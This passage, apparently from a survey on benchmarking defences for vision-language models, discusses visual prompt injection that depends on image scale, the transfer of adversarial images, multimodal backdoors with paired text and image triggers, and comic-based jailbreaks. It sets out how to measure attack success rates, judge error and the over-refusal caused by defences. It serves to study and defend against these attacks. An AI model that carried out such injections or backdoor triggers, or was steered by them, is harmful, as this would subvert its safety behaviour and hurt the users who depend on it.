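*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) measures how much image size alone can affect an attack's success. The attack hides a message that a VLM misses at full size (512 × 512 pixels) but picks up once the image is shrunk. The paper tests the same 300 images at 64, 128, 224 and 336 pixels. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell by 41 percentage points between 64 and 128 pixels. At 128 pixels, the ASR of individual models ranged from 7.0 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash to 30.7 per cent on a Claude model. At 224 and 336 pixels, it was at most 10.7 per cent on every model. A defence tested at CLIP's usual 224 pixels would therefore look effective mainly because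 the attack rarely works at that size.

For open models, a benchmark can handle differences in input size by recording the size for which each attack was built and supplying the exact resizing code. This is harder for hosted models. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found that providers of these models often resize or pad images in undocumented ways, which can distort an attacker's changes. A team that sends a stored image to a hosted model may therefore not know what the model received.

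### Do altered images transfer between models?

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one used to build it. Stored inputs are useful for testing new models only to the extent that they transfer. Measurements of how well they transfer vary widely.

Image jailbreaks have the lowest transfer rates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from 2024 that found little or no transfer between VLMs, even for images optimised against eight VLMs at once. Gupta and colleagues then tried text jailbreaks on 16 VLMs with the usual encoder and connector, building each attack on two of the models and testing it on the other 14. The ASR on individual models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and transfer seemed stronger between VLMs with the same language model.

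They attribute the difference to the connectors. When they compared how VLMs represented 100 ordinary test images, no two models had similar representations just after the connector. An image tuned to one model's representation may therefore have little effect on another, whereas all the models receive the same words. The experiments didn't cover models that process images without a separate encoder.

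Attacks that make a model misidentify the contents of an image transfer better. The 2025 paper *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* took images altered to fool ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, and tested them on twelve VLMs that had to name the main object. It reports an average attack success rate of 58.6 per cent for one existing method and 66.5 per cent for an improved version.

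*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) took images designed to make a model misclassify a scene and reused them unchanged for captions and questions, on VLMs with two different image encoders. The false object appeared in 29.9 per cent of captions for ordinary photographs and 41.1 per cent for infrared images. For questions about objects, the figures were 23.4 and 47.3 per cent.

Attacks can also transfer well to hosted models, but their success rates change as the models do. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for M-Attack, which uses open models to create altered images. M-Attack had succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on models such as GPT-4o. Among newer models, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 85 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A revised version of the attack raised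 these rates to 60 and 97 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra would look far more robust than GPT-4o on a benchmark that included only the original M-Attack. Part of that gap is due to the attack's age, since the revised version closed 20 points of it.

These studies use different goals, judges and limits on the attacker, so they don't establish a normal rate of transfer. Making a model name the wrong object is easier than making it break its safety rules. A benchmark therefore can't use a high ASR on one VLM in place of the no-defence check on another.

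### Attacks spread across images and text

When an attack uses two kinds of data, the benchmark has to store both parts and record how they are combined, including the order of the image and the prompt. It also has to check which part makes the attack succeed.

Four of the attacks in BackdoorVLM have a trigger in the text and another in the image. For targeted refusal on LLaVA-1.5, the simplest of them had an attack success rate of 100 per cent with both triggers or the text trigger alone, but 0 per cent with the image trigger alone. The model had learned to respond only to the trigger word, so a defence that removed odd words would pass this test, but one that removed only suspicious image patches would fail.

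The team then added training examples that had only one of the triggers and a normal answer. This made the VL-Trojan attack depend on the combination. Its ASR on LLaVA-1.5 was 9.3 per cent with the text trigger alone and 98.8 per cent with both. The same change had little effect on the simplest attack, which still worked 79.1 per cent of the time with the text trigger alone. The no-defence check for a two-part attack should therefore include three runs, one with each part alone and one with both.

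Attacks that take several turns, such as PHANTOM's IDEATOR method, are harder to store. If a benchmark saves the attacker's messages as fixed text, a later message may respond to something the original model wrote but the new model didn't, and the attack could fail because the conversation no longer makes sense. Storing a procedure that generates each message from the new model's replies avoids this, but different defences will then face different messages.

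### Defences that change the input

Some defences compress, blur or otherwise alter an image before the model processes it. Stored attack images can make these defences look stronger than they are, because the attacker did not design the images to work after compression or blurring.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested two image jailbreaks on Qwen-VL, which had ASRs of 61 and 92 per cent without further changes to the images. JPEG compression and blur reduced both ASRs to low levels. Resizing and cropping also reduced them noticeably, while mild random noise had less effect. In the InstructBLIP experiment on AdvBench, light JPEG compression (quality 95) lowered the ASR only from 77.9 to 75.3 per cent. The effect of compression depends on the attack, the model and the strength of the compression.

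These defences are less effective against attacks that don't rely on delicate pixel changes, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). For example, a harmful request written in large letters in an image remains readable after mild compression. A benchmark should therefore include both kinds of attack and report results for each separately. Taking the compression into account when building the image would make a harder test, but that would be an adaptive attack rather than a rerun of a past one.

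Converting altered images to JPEG to save space may weaken the attacks before anyone runs them, so maintainers should store the images in a format that preserves every pixel, such as PNG. Teams should also record whether a defence acts before or after the model's own resizing, because compressing a large image and then shrinking it gives different pixels from shrinking it first.

### Hosted models that change or disappear

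Many of the most widely used VLMs are hosted, so a team can't save a copy for later tests. The provider may replace a model, change the filters around it or withdraw it.

Gallivanone and colleagues ran samples of their stored attacks on three successive versions of Claude Opus. They planned to use a fixed set of 1,100 attacks for each method, and they scored all the answers with the same judge. BAP alters the image and the prompt together, while MML, FC-Attack and CS-DJ embed text in images.

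| Attack method | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 7.9% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| IDEATOR | 8.8% | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| MML | 56.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% |
| FC-Attack | 70.8% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| CS-DJ | 77.8% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Average of the five | 44.3% | 43.5% | 45.1% |

The average hardly changed, but between the first two versions BAP became more than five times as successful and MML almost stopped working. A defence tested with MML would have had plenty of attacks to stop on Opus 4.6 but almost none on Opus 4.7, where the test would have shown very little about the defence.

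Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 probably didn't face exactly the same MML attacks. The planned set had between 80 and 160 attacks in each category of harm, and the published MML percentages for Opus 4.7 can come from those numbers, but those for Opus 4.6 can't. A difference in the attacks is unlikely to explain a fall of 53 points, and the BAP figures fit the plan for all three versions.

Filters around the model may also account for part of any change. Hosted models sometimes returned an empty reply, most likely because of a content filter, and Gallivanone and colleagues counted these replies as failed attacks. Empty replies were much more common with the Claude Opus models than with the GPT or Gemini models.

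A team testing its own defence on a hosted model usually can't switch such filters off, so "no defence" means "no added defence". If the provider tightens its filter after the team measures the undefended rate but before it tests its defence, the team will wrongly attribute the filter's effect to its defence. The team can reduce this risk by sending each attack with and without its defence at about the same time, in random order.

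Several runs are also necessary because hosted models can give different answers to the same input, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Hu and colleagues used 200 images for each measurement and repeated the experiment six times to allow for this and for variation in their test images.

Once a provider retires a hosted model, nobody can test a new defence on it or fill in a missing result for an old one. A benchmark that uses a hosted model as its judge has the same problem. Saved answers, with the date and exact model version, let others check old scores but not produce new ones. The main comparison between defences should therefore use open models whose files the maintainers can keep. Results for hosted models are still worth reporting, because those are the systems people use, but each result describes one version on one date.

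## Scoring attacks the same way over time

A team can rerun an old attack with the same inputs on the same model and still get a different attack success rate (ASR), because the rate also depends on how the team counts successes. To keep scores comparable, a benchmark's maintainers have to either keep the definition of success, the number of attempts and the judge the same, or know how much changing each one affects the score.

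### What counts as a success

The term "attack success rate" covers several different measurements, depending on what the attacker wants.

| Attacker's aim | An attack succeeds if | Choices that change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP picks a wrong class | the model picks the attacker's label, or any wrong label | the list of labels; whether to count images the model already got wrong |
| An image search returns the wrong picture | the attacker's picture is among the first k results | k; the size of the collection |
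| A VLM inserts a phrase | the phrase appears in the answer | exact wording or paraphrase; the length of the answer |
| A VLM gives a harmful answer | the judge considers the answer harmful | the definition of harm; the judge; the cutoff |

Suppose an attack moves a picture from 400th to 8th place in a search of 1,000 images. The attack succeeds if the first ten results count and fails if only the first does. In a collection of 100,000 similar images, the same picture would rank around 800th, and the attack would fail under both rules. A benchmark therefore has to fix both the collection and k, the number of top results that count, and an average over the four rows of the table would have no clear meaning.

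A simple rule can score the first three rows, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires judgement. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested text models or agents for harmful behaviour. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judge model decide what counted as harmful.

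The definition of a successful attack matters in borderline cases. In one example, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A judge that looks for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as successful. A person might decide that the joke could not harm anyone.

Even with one judge and one definition, the cutoff can change the result. Wan and colleagues had a model score answers from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6 per cent when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3 per cent when they counted only 5s. Jia and colleagues use a stricter kind of rule, under which an attack succeeds only if the answer is harmful, does what the request asked and contains enough detail.

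### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a threat model has to fix three things:

- **the success criteria**, which determine which responses count;
- **a distribution of goals**, meaning the range of harmful requests an attacker might make and how common each is;
- **the conditions**, such as the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

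A real test only approximates this, because it uses a finite list of requests instead of the full distribution and a fallible judge instead of the criteria.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities make sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measures its own probability. They liken a lack of coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be useless.

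A poor list of requests can make an ASR invalid whichever judge is used. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found one where complying would clearly break the policy behind the list, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. With such a list, a model can get a high ASR by answering reasonable questions, and a defence can lower it by refusing them.

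### Repeated attempts

Extra tries raise an ASR, as in the comparison of one response with 392. They can also hide much of a defence's effect. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

Suppose a defence halves the attack success rate (ASR) for a single attempt, from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The ASR for 50 attempts then falls only from 92 to 72 per cent. A paper could correctly report either result.

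Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on two Llama 2 chat models. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of settings that control how the model picks its words. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose considerably as the settings became more random. Greater randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost no chance before, and small chances add up over 49 attempts.

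In another test, they sent the 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With 50 tries per request at a high temperature, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had an ASR of 88 per cent on this model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless, so 83 per cent doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. But the result suggests that a benchmark should include plain repetition as one of its attacks.

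An old single-attempt score isn't enough to calculate the score for 50 attempts, because the same average can hide different chances of success for each request. If every request has a 5 per cent chance, an average of 5 per cent rises to 92 per cent over 50 attempts. If half the requests have a 10 per cent chance and the rest have none, it rises to about 50 per cent. If one request in 20 always works and the others never do, it stays at 5 per cent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes a few attempts at each request, estimates how the chances vary between requests, and uses that spread to predict the ASR for a larger number of attempts. This method requires separate results for each request, which a published average doesn't provide.

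*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request as a success only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the score over 50 attempts would be practically zero. This score measures how reliable an attack is, but the chance of at least one success is usually more relevant to a defender whose attackers can keep trying.

Multimodal attacks raise the same issue when a request comes in several formats. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) placed harmful requests inside short comics in five formats, each with a different kind of task, such as writing an article or a speech. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the ASRs of the individual formats ranged from 17 to 67 per cent, but 90 per cent of the requests succeeded in at least one format. On GPT-5, the best single format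 reached 19 per cent, and 31.5 per cent of the requests succeeded in at least one. A later team that reran only one format would get a much lower ASR than the combined figure, even if the model had not changed.

### How judge errors change the score

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for a single attempt:

observed ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

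Here a is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successful.

Suppose a defence has a true ASR of 2 per cent and the judge detects 90 per cent of real successes. With an FPR of 10 per cent, the observed ASR is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.6 per cent. If the team switches to a judge with the same detection rate but an FPR of 2 per cent, the observed ASR falls by two thirds to 3.8 per cent, even though the defence has not changed.

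False positives matter most when a defence is good, because nearly every attack then fails and the judge could wrongly count any of those failures as a success. In the first case, false positives account for 9.8 of the 11.6 points.

If the judge has the same error rates on every defence, the ranking is still right, but the measured gap between two defences is smaller than the true gap because it is multiplied by TPR − FPR. Error rates often differ between systems, though. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true ASR of 50 per cent, and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. The observed ASRs are 46 and 60 per cent. This could happen if the TPR and FPR were 76 and 16 per cent on the first system but 90 and 30 per cent on the second. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same on both systems.

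Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, Haiku's ASR was 64 per cent and Sonnet's was 36 per cent.

Wan and colleagues tested this directly by applying eight judges to the same answers from two text models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under an attack called GCG. On the 520 answers from Llama 3, the ASR ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. The two judges at these extremes also disagreed about which model was safer:

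| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 answers from Llama 3. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The human labels come from one person, so they are only a reference point. The choice of judge mattered much less when the difference between attacks was large. All eight judges rated a second attack at least 58 points above GCG on both models.

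Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge marks 2 per cent of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, then over 50 attempts it will report at least one success for about 64 per cent of requests, even if the model never complies.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of text jailbreaks, people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed that 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.) In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest attack success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

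The paper also reports that four other judges did little better than chance. That result is hard to generalise, because people labelled only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful. The sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and it can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

### Measured errors on multimodal outputs

Four papers from 2026 compared automated judges with people on the outputs of multimodal models. They are *Reading Scene States*, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, *MMJailBench* (by Wang, Wang and colleagues) and the comic study.

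| Source | Judge | Comparison with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | majority vote of several models | missed 42.2% of harmful responses; wrongly flagged 23.4% of harmless ones |
| *Reading Scene States* | GPT-4o-mini | agreed on 92% of 50 responses; ASR of 72%, against 80% by human majority |
| *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* | a model with a scoring rubric | agreed on 80% of 250 responses; human labels would move the ASR by between −3.4 and +7.2 points |
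| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | ASR within 0.3 points of human experts |

The figures vary widely, and the most encouraging ones are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Reading Scene States*, 92 per cent agreement means that the judge and the human majority disagreed on four of the 50 responses. The human ASR is also higher by four responses, so in all four cases the people saw a success and the judge did not. The judge therefore caught 36 of the 40 successes and counted none of the 10 failures as successes. But with only 10 failures, the true FPR, which is the error rate that matters most for a good defence, could be as high as about 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

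The judge's 80 per cent agreement with human labels in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* is probably lower than usual, because the team chose many borderline answers. The shifts in ASR are more informative. Human labels would raise ASR by 7.2 points in one experimental condition and lower it by 3.4 in another, changing the gap between the two by 10.6 points. The paper's main rankings stayed the same, but rankings based on smaller differences might change.

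With the error rates from the comic study, a defence that cut the true attack success rate from 50 to 5 per cent would appear to cut it from 41 to 25 per cent. Tan and colleagues link these error rates to sensitive but harmless material and say the judges are more reliable on clearly harmful answers, so the judges may distort results less in other tests.

Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Reading Scene States*, the ASRs based on each of the three annotators' ratings ranged from 76 to 82 per cent. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated 2,904 responses from four models, and they agreed notably less about Claude Sonnet 3.5 than about the others. A follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), reports ASRs of 19 per cent for GPT-4o and 27 per cent for GPT-5. A rise of this size shows a difference between the models only if the raters applied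 the same standard to both.

### Models that could not read the attack

If a model misreads a harmful request written inside an image, the attack fails, but this doesn't show that the model would have refused. Wang and colleagues therefore report a conditional ASR as well as the ordinary one:

conditional ASR = successes / (all inputs − misread inputs)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 attacks work on an undefended model that reads every image correctly. A defence then blurs the images, so that the model misreads 500 of them, and 200 attacks still work. The ordinary ASR falls from 40 to 20 per cent, but the conditional ASR stays at 40 per cent (200/500). The defence stops attacks entirely by making images unreadable, so it will probably also prevent the model from reading harmless documents.

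In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the correction was small. Requests shown as images had an ASR of 40.6 per cent and a conditional ASR of 42.3 per cent. The models misread about 4 per cent of these inputs. The same requests typed as text had rates of 50.7 and 50.9 per cent. Misreading thus explains less than 2 points of the 10-percentage-point gap between images and text. These are averages over 16 models, and the correction could be much larger for a model that misreads more of its inputs.

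The conditional ASR also depends on how the judge labels misread inputs. Wang and colleagues count irrelevant answers as misreadings. If the judge labels an evasive answer as a misreading, it removes a successful defence from the calculation and makes the conditional ASR too high. A benchmark should therefore publish both rates and the number of misread inputs.

The measure also misses some kinds of inability. A weak model may read a request correctly and comply, but give too little detail to count. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that low scores under their rule can reflect either safety or limited ability. If a later version of the model writes better, its ASR could rise even though it complies no more often.

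### Why judges drift

A hosted judge can change or disappear. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that some model names don't refer to a fixed version, so the provider can put a new model behind the same name. To check for this, the team had every judge score the same 12 essays at the beginning, middle and end of the experiment. It expected silent drift but found none. The experiment seems to have lasted only a few days, so this is little reassurance for a benchmark meant to last for years.

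When the version does change, the effect is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma may have been slightly stricter. The newer Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a separate explanation for each. These proposals have nothing to do with safety, but the three kinds of change that Zhang and Yang distinguish apply to any judge:

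- If all scores move up or down together, maintainers can correct for the shift.
- If the order of the answers changes, no correction to the old scores will work, and the new judge has to score the old answers again.
- If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, maintainers should not use it.

Zhang and Yang propose running the new judge about 200 times on a fixed set of examples to find out which of these has happened. The examples need to resemble the real material, because in their tests the apparent shift for Gemma was almost three times as large on specially constructed examples as on ordinary proposals.

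A judge can change even if its model does not. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a hidden policy change by prompting the same model to be stricter. The benchmark's version record should therefore include the judge's prompt, settings and cutoff along with the model's name.

Content filters can also stop hosted judges from scoring answers, as happened with a few items in the same experiment. If the filter becomes stricter, more answers will go unscored, probably the most harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful requests to hosted models for judgement often led to account suspensions.

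### Keeping old answers and rescoring them

Saved answers also make it possible to rescore a model with a new judge after the model is no longer available, so maintainers should keep every answer in full, along with the exact input, the settings and the old judge's verdict. For repeated attempts, the record has to include every answer, not only the most harmful one, because otherwise nobody can later calculate the ASR for a smaller number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because existing records lacked this kind of detail. Some answers will be too dangerous to publish, but maintainers can still store them and rescore them on request.

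Maintainers can avoid silent updates by using an open judge and storing its files. Wang and colleagues trained one from an open language model with 8 billion parameters, using GPT-5's verdicts as examples. The ASR calculated from its verdicts was within 0.4 points of the ASR from GPT-5's. It has probably also learned some of GPT-5's mistakes, and a fixed judge may become less accurate as newer models write different kinds of answers.

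Replacing the judge occasionally may be better than keeping the same one forever. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on answers from stronger models scored answers from weaker, older models about as well as judges trained on those older answers. The paper did not test safety, but if the finding also holds there, maintainers could train a new judge on recent answers and use it to rescore the whole archive.

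A human-labelled calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have scored, lets maintainers estimate TPR and FPR and correct the ASR. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

a = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With an observed ASR of 11.6 per cent, a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent, the formula recovers the true rate of 2 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the calibration set and the test.

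That uncertainty can be large. If people labelled 200 failed attacks and the judge wrongly counted 20 of them as successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the FPR is roughly 6 to 14 per cent. The corrected ASR could then be anywhere from 0 to about 7 per cent. To distinguish between two good defences, a benchmark would need thousands of labelled failures or a judge with far fewer false positives.

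A single calibration set may not suit every defence either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers not to share a set between models by default, and to check whether TPR − FPR differs between them. Defences can change how a model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions one that trains a model to respond to unsafe requests with meaningless text, and warns that judges may be even less reliable on such output. At a minimum, people should label some answers from each new defence before reusing an old correction.

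When a judge has to change, maintainers can run the old and new judges on the same saved answers and publish both sets of scores. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of text jailbreaks, similarly reports attack success rates from two newer judges as well as those used in its main experiments. Wan and colleagues recommend using more than one judge when comparing attacks or models, to see whether the conclusion holds. Agreement between judges still cannot replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful requests on which nearly all the judges agreed but were consistently wrong.

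### What to report with the ASR

For a chatbot, the test of clean accuracy has to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a strict defence is most likely to block these by mistake.

Tan and colleagues paired their harmful comics with harmless ones on the same sensitive topics. Two of the three defences they tested, AdaShield and AsD, greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on many models, but on several they also raised the refusal rate for harmless comics by more than 80 percentage points. One of these models, Gemma 3 12B, had refused no harmless comics without a defence. The third defence, which asks the model to review its own answer, caused few extra refusals but stopped fewer attacks. AdaShield and AsD would rank far ahead of it if the defences were compared on ASR alone.

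The judge's errors affect refusal rates as well, so the calibration set should include harmless requests. The benchmark also has to keep the same harmless requests over time, because a defence will look less cautious if they are replaced with easier ones.

A defence's overhead includes any extra training and the delay it adds to each answer. For example, a defence that runs the model on eight altered copies of every image needs about eight times as much computing per answer as the undefended model. Recording the number of model runs as well as the time in seconds makes later comparisons easier, because the same defence will run faster on newer hardware.

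Finally, an ASR needs a confidence interval. If 10 of 200 attacks succeed, the ASR is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 9 per cent. More test inputs would narrow this interval, but they would not reduce the variation between random seeds, which researchers can measure only by repeating the training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises researchers to state which sources of randomness their interval covers. Publishing the score for each seed would let later teams calculate the variation between seeds.

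## Comparing scores across versions of a benchmark

Maintainers have to keep adding attacks, models and kinds of data to a benchmark, or it soon goes out of date. But each addition can change a defence's score even though the defence is the same. Suppose version 1 has three attacks, which succeed against a defence 60, 50 and 40 per cent of the time, giving an average attack success rate (ASR) of 50 per cent. If version 2 adds two weak attacks that each succeed 10 per cent of the time, the average falls to 34 per cent, and the defence seems to have improved by 16 percentage points.

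*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in tests of text jailbreaks. When the set of attacks changes between releases, readers can't tell whether a model has become more robust or has just faced different attacks.

### Version numbers and frozen tracks

The simplest precaution is to put a version number on every score and publish a change log with every release. The version number is more useful if it shows which scores readers can still compare. Maintainers could use the three-part version numbers common in software, such as "2.1.3".

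| Change | Example | Effect on old scores | Number to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects a score | Clearer instructions | None | Third |
| An addition | A new attack with its own column | Scores for each attack stay valid, but averages change | Second |
| An alteration | New resizing code, a new judge, a deleted image | Not comparable until someone reruns or rescores them | First |

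Bug fixes often belong in the last row. The corrections to WorkBench, for example, raised the same model's score by eight points.

When maintainers release version 2, they can keep version 1 working as a frozen track, with its original data, code and judge. A team with a new defence can then run both versions and get a direct score on the old one, which is better evidence than any statistical estimate. The frozen track also needs the old software libraries, and it stops working if it depends on a hosted model that the provider withdraws.

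Publishing a score for each attack also helps, because readers can then leave out the two new attacks and recover the old average of 50 per cent. They can recover the old worst case, the highest ASR of any attack, in the same way. Adding an attack can raise a defence's worst-case ASR but never lower it, so it tends to rise with each release.

### Reference defences

A reference defence is a fixed defence that maintainers run on every version of the benchmark. If the attack success rate against it rises from 40 per cent on version 1 to 60 per cent on version 2, the attacks in version 2 are harder for it to stop.

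This only works if the defence stays the same, and using the same name doesn't ensure that. BadCLIP's reported attack success rate against CleanCLIP ranges from 19.6 to 89.7 per cent, depending on who ran the experiment. Maintainers would have to freeze the defence's code and settings or, better, store the model it produced.

A reference defence on a hosted model is a less reliable point of comparison, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested detecting such changes by comparing a model's new answers with saved ones. They collected answers again from 16 hosted services, using 500 selected prompts for each, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. Maintainers can use such a check to find out that a reference has changed, but not to restore the old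 model.

### Putting two versions on one scale

If a team can't run its defence on the old version, maintainers can estimate the missing score from the reference defence. They can't just subtract the 20-point change, because a defence with an ASR of 10 per cent on version 2 would then get −10 per cent on version 1. Working with odds avoids this. An ASR of 60 per cent means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A simple model is

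log-odds of attack success = attack strength − defence robustness

Suppose a new defence has an ASR of 30 per cent on version 2 and a rival has an ASR of 20 per cent on version 1, but nobody has run either defence on the other version.

1. The reference defence's ASR of 40 per cent on version 1 gives log-odds of −0.405. Its 60 per cent on version 2 gives +0.405. Its robustness hasn't changed, so the attacks in version 2 are stronger by 0.81.
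2. The new defence's 30 per cent on version 2 gives log-odds of −0.85. Subtracting 0.81 gives −1.66 on version 1.
3. Converting back, 1 / (1 + e^1.66) is about 16 per cent.

The new defence should therefore beat the rival on version 1, with a score of 16 per cent to the rival's 20 per cent, although its published score is ten points worse.

If each of the three rates used in the estimate comes from 200 independent attacks, the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 24 per cent, which includes the rival's score.

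The expected score on version 1 also depends on the choice of reference defence. Under the model, a second reference with an ASR of 10 per cent on version 1 should have 20 per cent on version 2, since that is also a shift of 0.81. If the second reference instead went from 30 to 35 per cent, the shift would be only 0.23. Using that reference alone would give the new defence an expected score of 25 per cent on version 1, worse than the rival's. Maintainers therefore need several reference defences of different kinds, and should publish the shift for each. If the shifts differ by more than chance would explain, a single conversion between the versions isn't reliable.

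Good references have an ASR well away from 0 and 100 per cent. An undefended model takes no extra work to include, but strong backdoors work on it almost every time. In a test with 1,000 images, a different result on just ten of them can raise the ASR from 98.8 to 99.8 per cent, which shifts the log-odds by 1.8. An ASR of exactly 0 or 100 per cent has no finite log-odds.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar model on a much larger scale, to compare AI capabilities. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

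score = σ(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

where σ converts log-odds back into a share between 0 and 1. The slope, which each benchmark has its own value for, describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the scores, so the scale has no natural zero. The team set it by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

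This method needs models that have been scored on several benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model that had scores on three or fewer. Most defence papers probably test too few attacks to pass a similar rule. Ho and colleagues also think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models do well on those benchmarks yet. A new attack that beats almost every defence would be hard to place on a common scale for the same reason. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those compared, funded the work and employs two of its five authors.

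Maintainers can also link two versions through attacks that appear in both. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) does this to compare safety scores between languages. It selects 40 "anchor" prompts that seem to behave alike in every language and uses them to set the common scale. Choosing stable prompts before a common scale exists is somewhat circular, so the paper tests its selection method on simulated data in which the stable prompts are known. Attacks shared by two versions of a multimodal benchmark need similar care, because an altered image isn't a stable anchor if version 2 resizes it differently.

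### When attacks rank defences differently

The simple model assumes that every attack ranks the defences in the same order. This assumption fails for a defence tuned to particular triggers. Suppose a defence has learned to ignore the patterns used in version 1 and has an ASR of 1 per cent there. The model predicts about 2 per cent on version 2, but the true figure could be 60 per cent if version 2 uses patterns that were not in version 1.

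Which attack is stronger also varies between real defences. On ResNet-50, the text trigger was weaker than the triangles against CleanCLIP but stronger against PAR, so the ranking of the two triggers would depend on which defence was used as the reference.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption on a large set of text prompts, using answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They treated each prompt like an exam question. The simple statistical model gives every prompt the same slope, which means that all prompts separate strong language models from weak ones equally sharply. This model did not fit the data on any of the eight benchmarks, and the slopes varied about tenfold within each one.

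Adding slopes does not solve the whole problem, because a single underlying score explained only 47 per cent of the variation in the models' results across the benchmarks, while three scores explained 77 per cent. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Using a single "safety" scale would mean counting one of these tendencies as good and hiding the other.

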